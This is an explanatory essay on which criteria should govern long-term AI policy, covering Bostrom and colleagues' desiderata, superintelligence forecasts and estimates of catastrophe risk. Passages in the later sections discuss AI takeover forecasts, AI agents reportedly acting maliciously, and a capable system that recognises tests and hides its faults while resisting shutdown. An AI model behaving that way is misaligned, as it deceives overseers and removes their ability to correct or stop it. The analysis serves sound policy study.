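# Which criteria should govern long-term AI policy under uncertainty: avoiding catastrophe, keeping options open and sharing the benefits

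## What is being decided, and what makes the uncertainty unusual?

Long-term AI policy consists of the laws, treaties, company commitments and public spending that people adopt because of what artificial intelligence may do to society over decades and generations. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats an impact as long-term if many future generations would feel it. It looks for changes in the chance of three outcomes: a global catastrophe, early human extinction, and some feature of the world becoming fixed for a very long time. It also looks for lasting changes in how good the world is, such as the end of all disease.

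A criterion is a property people use to judge one policy better or worse than another. The three at issue are avoiding catastrophe, keeping options open and sharing the benefits. The questions are what justifies each one and whether it should count for more in AI policy than in ordinary policy, such as transport or pensions. A finance minister could accept that avoiding catastrophe matters in every field and still see no reason to give it extra weight in AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that some considerations do deserve extra weight in AI policy, whatever a person's politics.

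These questions are timely in late 2026 because AI now does part of the work of building AI, while governments are still choosing the rules. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The White House had also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

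### Who makes the policy

AI policy involves technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations as well as legislators, and Bostrom and colleagues also count the norms and arrangements that come from these groups as governance. In practice, public and private rules overlap. For example, California and New York require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to publish the policies they write for addressing catastrophic risks, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI.

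Some proposals in Washington are much stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

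Treaties are so far mainly proposals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites the best known, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Winter and Bullock think such a treaty is a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future.

### Transformative AI, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

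Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI by its effects and leaves open which abilities would produce them. AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of employing people, would very likely qualify. A much narrower system might also qualify if it made surveillance powerful enough to reorder society.

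Superintelligence is general AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Others use the word for lower thresholds, which affects what their forecasts and bills cover. Patel forecasts AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field but need not greatly exceed them. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system with a few very dangerous skills could therefore fall under the ban without being superintelligent in the usual sense.

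An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered most of that potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition, using two examples. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. In the other, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. The second is also an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that, once established, persists for a very long time. Even someone living just after such a takeover could not be sure that it would last, so policymakers have to estimate in advance the chance that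 a loss would be permanent.

### The three criteria

A policy is better by the criterion of avoiding catastrophe if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. The Sanders–Casar ban is a drastic example, and the California and New York laws are a mild one, because a developer that has to publish its plans for catastrophic risks has to make such plans.

The criterion of keeping options open favors policies that leave more good choices to people who will know more. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called its option value. Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on their capacity to regulate later. Building that capacity means recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information-sharing, and drafting flexible legal powers, all of which takes years. A government that started only once the danger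 was clear would already have lost some of its choices, so keeping options open requires early preparation.

The third criterion, shared benefit, is that everyone affected by advanced AI should receive a real share of its gains. A country could, for example, tax the profits of AI companies and divide the money equally among its residents, but this would miss most of the people affected, because they live in other countries. In June 2026, Patel asked the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* how best to tax and redistribute the wealth that AI generates, and how countries outside the AI supply chain can get a stake in it.

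### Known risks and deep uncertainty

Much ordinary policy deals with risks whose probabilities people know fairly well. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.05 to 0.08% a year, according to the actuarial figures Bostrom uses. An insurer with 100,000 such customers can expect 50 to 80 deaths next year and set its premiums accordingly, without knowing who will die. It can correct the estimate each year as it records the actual deaths.

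Nobody has the equivalent of an insurer's mortality table for superintelligence. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. The model here is an account of what causes what. Insurers know roughly how age and illness lead to death, but AI researchers disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research.

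Forecasters misjudge ordinary technologies too. Winter and Bullock recount that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. But the agency got new figures every year and could correct its forecasts. With AI, there may be no chance to correct a mistake, because it could lead to an existential catastrophe, which is permanent by definition. Developers may also not know at first what a new system can do, which makes it hard even to decide what to forecast.

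### When will AI match the best human experts?

Informed people disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers now looked at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Patel expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

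Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's view. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the field. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Researchers at an AI laboratory mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress in the parts of AI research that a test can score, but a weaker reason to expect the same progress in every field by 2030.

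Some readers were unconvinced, including one who uses AI at work every day and wrote that nothing of the kind was visible there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees, conceding that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

In the 27 November podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel asked them how likely it was that an explosive speed-up would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

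The two numbers come from different models of how AI research will go. In one, better AI systems use a fixed stock of computers and a fixed supply of real-world data more efficiently to do AI research, which yields still better systems. If this loop runs long enough before it stops, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn, would soon disappear.

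The evidence so far does not settle the matter. Patel reports that the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the gain. This is a large effect, but it is compatible with both accounts, because Erdil doubts only that such gains will keep compounding for long. If a government planned for an intermediate probability of 35%, that figure would describe neither account well. The government has perhaps two years to prepare if the gains keep compounding, but may have more than a decade if they do not.

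Other forecasts widen the range. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year and be powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Ten years earlier, Karnofsky would say only that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. These forecasts concern different events, so any comparison is inexact. Still, Patel's estimate moved by several years in about three months, which makes it much less stable than the figures in a mortality table.

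Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan under either forecast, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development.

### Whose interests count

People who agreed on every date and probability could still disagree about policy if they valued the outcomes differently. One such disagreement is about people who do not exist yet.

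Bostrom studies when to launch superintelligence using a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who already exist. Individual deaths matter greatly on this view, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss. Philosophers often define person-affecting views more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a version that covers anyone who does or will exist, so that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for at least one such person.

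An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. The simplest version, the total view, ranks outcomes by the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. Humanity might flourish for billions of years, so on this view extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now living, as Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) explain in *Population Ethics*. The total view also has the awkward implication that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

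Suppose two ministers agree that delaying superintelligence by ten years would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average. But at today's rate, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. If superintelligence could have saved even a fifth of them, a minister who counts only existing people has reason to oppose the delay. A minister who takes the total view also counts the one-point higher chance that all later generations will exist, and so has reason to support it.

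## How can a feature of AI change how much a criterion should count?

Bostrom and colleagues ask whether advanced AI gives both ministers a reason to change their priorities in the same direction, rather than which minister is right about the ten-year delay. They call this the vector field approach. A vector field is a map with an arrow at every point, like a weather chart that shows the wind at each place. Here the points are moral and political views, and each arrow shows how someone with that view should change their priorities if superintelligence is coming.

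Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first made the argument in 2016 in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, which already derived a list of considerations that deserve extra weight in AI policy. They added the vector field label in a 2018 revision, and the argument became a book chapter in 2020. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* raises the possibility that they added the label because people kept treating the paper as a defence of particular values.

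### From a circumstance to a change of emphasis

The analyst starts with an objective, such as economic equality, and the emphasis, X, that a person thinks states should give it today. The analyst then identifies a special circumstance, Y, which is a feature of advanced AI that is absent or weaker in ordinary policy. The same person, with the same values, works out how much emphasis the objective should get if Y holds. This new emphasis is f_Y(X), where f_Y is the rule that turns the old emphasis into the new one. The analyst then compares the results for people with different values and looks for a pattern.

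The rule can add a fixed amount to the emphasis someone places on an objective, for example two points on a ten-point scale. It could also multiply that emphasis, so someone who starts at zero would stay there if the rule doubles the emphasis but rise to two if it adds two points. The rule can even change what the objective means, because some kinds of inequality may stop mattering in a world with superintelligence while others become more important.

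If AI had a different implication for every ideology, f would be just a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each one. Analysts would then have to defend one ideology or work through them all. So the approach depends on finding a pattern across ideologies, and Bostrom and colleagues have to argue for one separately in each circumstance.

They also assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence may arrive this century, so their conclusions are conditional on that assumption. A government that gives Y a 20% probability still has to decide how far to move now, and it cannot work that out from f alone.

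### One circumstance and three starting views

The importance of keeping wealth and power from collecting in a few hands depends partly on what Bostrom and colleagues call reshuffling. AI could concentrate wealth and power and also change who holds them, so that a person's present rank would be a poor predictor of their future rank. This could happen in several ways. If AI replaces most labour, more income goes to the owners of capital, and capital income is less evenly spread than wages. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automated security and surveillance might let a regime survive without wide support.

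Suppose an egalitarian, a libertarian and a nationalist give this objective 8, 1 and 3 points out of 10 today. The egalitarian expects wider gaps between rich and poor and moves up to 10. The libertarian accepts unequal wealth that comes from voluntary exchange but objects to coercion, and moves up to 3 because a regime that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation can easily coerce them. The nationalist wants the country to govern itself, which a foreign state or company with superintelligence could make impossible, and moves up to 5. With these invented numbers, f raises all three scores by two points, though the egalitarian's is still seven points above the libertarian's.

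A nationalist who expects their own country to build superintelligence first is a harder case, because they might welcome the concentration of power and drop from 3 to 0. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this, since they recommend continuity only to people who object to such shifts on moral grounds or expect to lose from them. Part of the pattern therefore depends on nobody knowing who will win. If one country pulled clearly ahead, its nationalists would have less reason to shift in the same direction as the others.

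### Why "attack each other more" is not on the list

Nationalists in several countries might each conclude that they should race harder for superintelligence. Different views would lead to the same advice here too, but Bostrom and colleagues would not want it on their list. They exclude such advice with a universalizability test, in which they word the advice to apply to everyone and then check whether anyone would want everyone to follow it. In their example, AI gives two actors stronger reasons to harm each other. The general advice would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which nobody would want everyone to do.

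"Make useful products available sooner" passes the test, while "get there before your rivals" fails it. But removing that advice from the list doesn't weaken the incentive behind it, so a government that would gain from winning a race will still be tempted to run it. The list therefore shows what people have common reason to want but doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

### The circumstances and the desiderata

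Bostrom and colleagues identify 13 special circumstances and derive 12 desiderata from them. A desideratum is a desirable property of a policy, or of the way people make it.

| Heading | Special circumstance | Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technological opportunity | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives eventually, and useful products arrive soon |
| | AI risk | AI safety | Developers can make superintelligence behave as intended, and they proceed with caution |
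| | Catastrophic failures of global coordination | Conditional stabilization | If only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe, someone takes them in time |
| | Turbulence | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly and adapt to change |
| Allocation | Risk externalities | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
| | Cornucopia (extreme abundance) | Epsilon-magnanimity | Society meets many aims that few people oppose and that cost a tiny share of its resources |
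| | Reshuffling; veil of ignorance (nobody knows who will win) | Continuity | Institutions stay stable, and wealth and power do not shift more than necessary |
| Population | Interests of digital minds | Mind crime prevention | People avoid mistreating digital minds that can feel |
| | Population dynamics | Population policy | Societies coordinate the creation of new beings to prevent mass poverty and political erosion |
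| Process | Epistemic challenge (novel, deep and technical questions) | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers can rethink basic assumptions and understand the technology |
| | Pace | Speed and decisiveness | Institutions can act quickly worldwide, or can slow AI down enough to keep up |
| | Undermining of norms | Adaptability | Rules, norms and laws can change to fit new conditions |

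The population entries are about digital minds, which might be very cheap to copy. If these minds could vote, a group of them could win elections by copying themselves. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit copying, or accept that power goes to whoever can pay for the most copies.

"Undermining" covers principles that work today but might stop working, such as consent. Many deals are acceptable because both sides agreed to them, but agreement would count for much less if an AI could persuade almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the law might then recognise a person's consent only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

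Avoiding catastrophe appears most directly as AI safety and conditional stabilization, and shared benefit as universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity.

### Where option value appears

Several entries depend on option value, though it has no entry of its own. Adaptability is the clearest example, since a society that can rewrite its rules keeps its choice of rules open. Speed and decisiveness matter because a choice is worth little to a government that cannot make it in time. An alternative form of that entry is to slow AI down so that ordinary institutions can keep pace, which also preserves choices. Conditional stabilization means having a drastic measure ready but using it only if catastrophe is likely without it.

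The entry on wisdom also touches on option value, since Bostrom and colleagues take wisdom to include the ability to abandon a catastrophically mistaken plan. In all these places, keeping options open is a means to good decisions, so the table only indirectly supports the claim that option value deserves extra weight in its own right. Drastic stabilization is a further complication, because it could mean a single world authority or intensive global surveillance, and using that option might close many others.

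### Does the method smuggle in a baseline?

Bostrom and colleagues aim to be somewhat neutral between common views, but to avoid an argument over first principles, their method takes each person's present emphasis as given. Someone who doesn't care about foreigners gives their interests a weight of zero, and if the rule adjusts weights by multiplying them, that weight stays at zero. The method can show this person what AI changes, but not that their starting point was wrong.

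The choice of views is also not entirely neutral. Bostrom and colleagues look for directions that suit views and interests common "amongst influential actors". This makes sense for advice that has to win support, but people without influence may hold different views, and the method doesn't ensure that anyone checks theirs.

This matters most for continuity. If AI randomly swapped people's places in the wealth distribution, those who are badly off now would gain on average, at the expense of present elites, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and see little point in having a few people swap places. That reply works for unselfish egalitarians, but it doesn't answer a poor person who reasons from self-interest, which the method otherwise accepts as a legitimate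 starting point. So the argument gives some badly off people no reason to put more weight on continuity.

A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* objects more broadly that the same fact about AI may matter in barely related ways to someone who thinks mostly about material consumption and someone who thinks mostly about dignity and relationships. This objection is strong for abundance, which does more for consumption than for dignity, but weak for extinction, which would end both.

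### Is the list complete?

Bostrom and colleagues say more than once that they do not claim their list of desiderata is complete. One reader could not tell what share of the important desiderata the group thought it had found, and guesses that it wrote down the obvious starting points. The part of the list on process grew from one desideratum in 2016, "responsibility and wisdom", to three by 2018.

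No test could prove such a list complete, but people can look for gaps, for example by checking whether it covers the outcomes that other researchers fear. Lock-in is a good test because Clarke and Whittlestone include it among the main long-term impacts of AI. The table has no entry specifically against lock-in. Continuity covers part of it, since a regime that never falls usually needs concentrated power, and adaptability covers another part. But a society could also settle permanently on mediocre values while power stays widely spread. No entry clearly covers that case, so a policymaker who used the table as a checklist could miss it.

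### Do nuclear and biological technology have the same features?

A circumstance counts as special if it is present in AI in an unusual way or to an unusual degree, even if it isn't unique to AI. This is easy to show when comparing AI with transport or pensions, but much harder when comparing it with nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have peaceful and harmful uses, matter greatly to national strategy and could cause global harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that both carry irreversible risks. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the founders of the global nuclear order also found the prospects of nuclear energy as uncertain as policymakers now find those of AI.

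AI also differs greatly from nuclear technology. Hatz finds that researchers repeatedly mention that AI is software, its speed, that private firms lead its development, that agreements are hard to verify, and that there is no consensus on its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences matter more than the similarities because tens of firms and countries are developing AI.

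Physical materials are easier to control than software, which may be one reason why nuclear weapons spread less than people feared. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer concludes that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance may be a useful model. If it is easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better one.

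Of the features in the table, pace and failures of coordination are therefore probably more serious for AI than for earlier technologies, but they are not new. The reader's notes instead suggest that the entries on allocation and process would fit any technological revolution, while those on efficiency and population depend on the details of AI. This seems right about population, because AI systems, unlike uranium or viruses, might be able to vote and copy themselves into a majority. It is less convincing about efficiency, because a nuclear war would also be a catastrophic failure of coordination. The most distinctive features of AI are that it might replace nearly all human labour, might have interests of its own, and can help build its successors.

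This limits what Bostrom and colleagues can conclude, but doesn't refute them. A feature that justifies giving a criterion extra weight in AI policy also justifies it in nuclear or biological policy, wherever the feature is equally strong. Avoiding catastrophe would then count for more in AI policy than in pensions policy, but might count just as much in nuclear policy.

Nuclear history also includes a real case in which a new circumstance changed priorities. Hatz reports that between 1944 and 1951, great powers seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one work in the review concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make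 American dominance permanent. The powers shared a reason to want more control, but this was not enough to make them agree on who should have it.

The technologies also overlap. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar in California, where more than 100 experts discussed how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. If AI makes a biological weapon easier to build, some of the risk from AI is biological risk, so a government cannot weigh the two separately.

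### When two desiderata pull apart

According to the table, expeditious progress and AI safety both deserve extra weight. But speed and safety can conflict, as when extra testing delays a cure. Suppose a minister today gives speed, safety and public cost 4 points each, and the prospect of superintelligence raises speed and safety to 8. The minister now has reason to spend more public money on both. This doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety, because their weights are still equal. To change that choice, someone would have to show that AI raises one of them by more than the other.

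Bostrom and colleagues do not try to show this. They say that a strong proposal would ideally satisfy every desideratum to a high degree. They also describe AI safety as having techniques that work "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". If developers had such techniques, speed and safety would seldom conflict. The hard case is when developers lack them, and the table gives no ranking for that case.

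The problem also arises within a single entry, expeditious progress, which includes both that safe superintelligence eventually arrives and that it arrives soon enough to benefit people now alive. Bostrom and colleagues say that the balance between these depends on a person's values, so the two ministers are back to their original disagreement. The vector field approach is therefore much more useful for weighing AI's special concerns against ordinary ones, such as cost and convenience, than for weighing those special concerns against each other.

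Even a step in an agreed direction can make things worse when the parts of an ideal work only in combination. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of second best. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) gives the example of someone who wants pasta with sauce but has no noodles. A burrito would be a better dinner than a bowl of sauce, although the sauce is closer to the original plan. The process entries carry the same risk. A government that became faster and more decisive without understanding AI any better could impose a mistaken rule on the whole world in a week.

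Berg thinks that people making large and complicated changes need some picture of where they want to end up, but concedes that they can recognise some obvious wrongs without one. Extinction is surely as obvious as any of these, so the argument for avoiding catastrophe depends less on such a picture than an argument for a particular distribution of wealth does. Efforts to avoid catastrophe can still do harm, for example if surveillance meant to prevent one helps a dictator stay in power.

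### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who cannot agree on an ideal may still agree on what to do. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure species might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without giving up their deeper beliefs.

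Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose such agreements on AI policy between researchers who worry about present harms, like biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more capable systems. The approach suits cases in which the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. For example, both groups could support limits on opaque systems that shape what people believe, the first to stop companies from manipulating their users and the second to stop one generation from fixing its values in place forever.

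One encouraging precedent for cooperation is a 1975 meeting, also at Asilomar, where biologists and lawyers set shared standards for research that recombines DNA. In the early 2000s, by contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and, Stix and Maas think, missed a chance to engage politicians. A few chosen cases cannot show how often cooperation succeeds, but they make it plausible that a divided field has less influence.

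The vector field approach and the incompletely theorized agreement have opposite weaknesses. Bostrom and colleagues give reasons but leave concrete measures to later work. A libertarian and an egalitarian could both endorse "AI safety" and then disagree completely about a ban on superintelligence. Stix and Maas warn against agreements that stop at such vague principles, because they hide disagreement without leading to action.

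An agreement on measures alone is more practical, but it can break down easily. If the parties never discuss their reasons, they may not know which change in AI would end their cooperation. They may also miss the debate that would have led to a better policy. Identifying a special circumstance helps because it makes clear what the extra weight depends on. For example, if developers found a cheap and reliable way to control superintelligence, everyone would know that the case for extra caution had weakened.

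The two ministers could use both methods. Suppose three months of testing before the launch of a superintelligence would lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. That would save 40 million existing people on average. About 15 million people would die during those three months, and superintelligence could have saved only some of them. Both the minister who counts only existing people and the one who also counts future generations can therefore support the test. They would still disagree about the ten-year delay.

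## Why should avoiding catastrophe count for more than usual?

Governments already try to prevent disasters, so the case for giving extra weight to avoiding an AI catastrophe has to show how it would differ from a flood or a train crash. The argument has four premises: the probability of an existential catastrophe is not very small, the loss would be permanent, nobody can learn to prevent such a catastrophe by experiencing a few first, and competition leads each company and country to take more risk than they would all choose together.

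### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, in which a panel of AI experts answered questions about a different event, AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

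In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave two forecasts about an AI takeover, by which he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). His one-year forecast of about 10% comes from a podcast summarised in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also given a figure, which appears in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

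| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
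| Christiano, if AI develops as fast as possible | AI takeover | Next three years | About 50% |
| Hinton | "Doom", loosely defined | No date | 10–20% |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they refer to different events. The expert panel's question includes disasters from which humanity might recover, but not a permanent takeover that kills nobody.

Hinton calls all such estimates wild guesses. They also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when a Harvard audience was asked a similar question, probably in part because people who already worried about AI were more likely to attend. Asking AI systems adds little. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, but concludes that their answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys.

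These weaknesses make any precise figure doubtful, but they don't make the risk negligible. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the researchers' median of 5% is about right, and otherwise no risk. That person should still put the risk at 0.5%, which is higher than the share of people who died of Covid-19. To put it at one in a million, they would have to be almost certain that the researchers are wrong.

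Scribner reports that AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously in 2026, but also that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The incidents are some direct evidence that AI may not always stay within the limits people set, but they provide little evidence about whether it could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

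### Why some people expect much less danger

If only superintelligence could take over, the risk of takeover is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it then takes over. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, so a 10% takeover risk implies that it would take over in roughly three in ten of the cases where it arrives. A sceptic can dispute either the chance that it arrives or the chance that it then takes over.

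The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes the first. Many predictions of superintelligence assume that AI will improve itself faster and faster. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that existing systems can rewrite their own software and improve the algorithms that train them, but sees no sign that these gains sustain one another. Klainerman compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts of a cell but nobody has assembled them into a living one. Klainerman also points out that AI improves by pursuing targets people set, and asks what target could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

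This is a good reason to doubt that a runaway process is inevitable. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since AI that speeds up human researchers can bring superintelligence closer even if it never sustains its own improvement. Anthropic's figures suggest that this is already happening. Some dangers don't require superintelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes deliberate misuse, careless organisations and the hasty deployment of limited systems among the possible causes of human extinction.

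Other sceptics doubt that powerful AI would be so destructive. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Some members of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Even someone persuaded by these arguments needs a reason to put the risk at, say, one in a million rather than one in a hundred. Klainerman doesn't offer a figure, and LeCun says any estimate would be a wild guess.

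### Would the loss be permanent?

People live in many different places and conditions, so some would probably survive even an extreme disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that evidence of severe harm is not yet evidence of extinction. In their outline, a dangerous use of AI ends in an existential catastrophe only after it affects the real world, spreads widely, continues despite attempts to stop it, causes a catastrophe for civilisation and prevents recovery.

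That makes six steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 12% chance of happening. At 50% a step, the chance would be under 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach very different overall estimates. The risk would be higher if there were several routes to catastrophe, and a superintelligence that could defeat one safeguard might easily defeat the next.

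Permanent disempowerment could happen more quietly, with governments and companies handing over more and more decisions to AI until people had no realistic way to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone would not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people might keep the power to reverse it. The survival skills that make extinction unlikely offer no protection against this kind of catastrophe, because it can happen without a dramatic failure.

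After an ordinary disaster, other people survive to rebuild, look after the victims' families and change the rules. An existential catastrophe from AI would leave nobody able to do this. Permanence alone does not make AI special, since every fatal road accident is permanent for the person who dies.

### Can people learn from smaller failures?

Aviation became safe largely through trial and error. Investigators study a crash, find the faulty part or procedure, and make airlines fix it. Nobody could do the same after human extinction, so people would have to prevent it at the first attempt.

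People could still learn from smaller failures. The median expert on the panel saw a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event might change public opinion and lead to better safeguards, but it might come too late. The experts see only a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031, if it happens at all, which makes the overall chance by then about 15%. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a takeover could well come before any disaster of that size.

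People may also learn the wrong lessons from smaller failures. Developers can correct an AI system's obvious mistakes, but a system that can recognise a test and hide its faults may behave well until nobody can stop it, and its good record would make people trust it more. Learning from failure is therefore much more useful against misuse and careless design than against deliberate deception by a capable system. The premise is true of the final catastrophe but only partly true of the events that lead up to it, which is a strong reason to investigate minor incidents thoroughly.

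### How competition adds to the risk

Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it adds a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. If the company has 10,000 employees, their share of that loss is a tenth of one life. Even a company that cared deeply about its own staff would have a strong financial reason to skip the test. This is a risk externality, a risk that one party places on others who neither chose it nor are paid to bear it.

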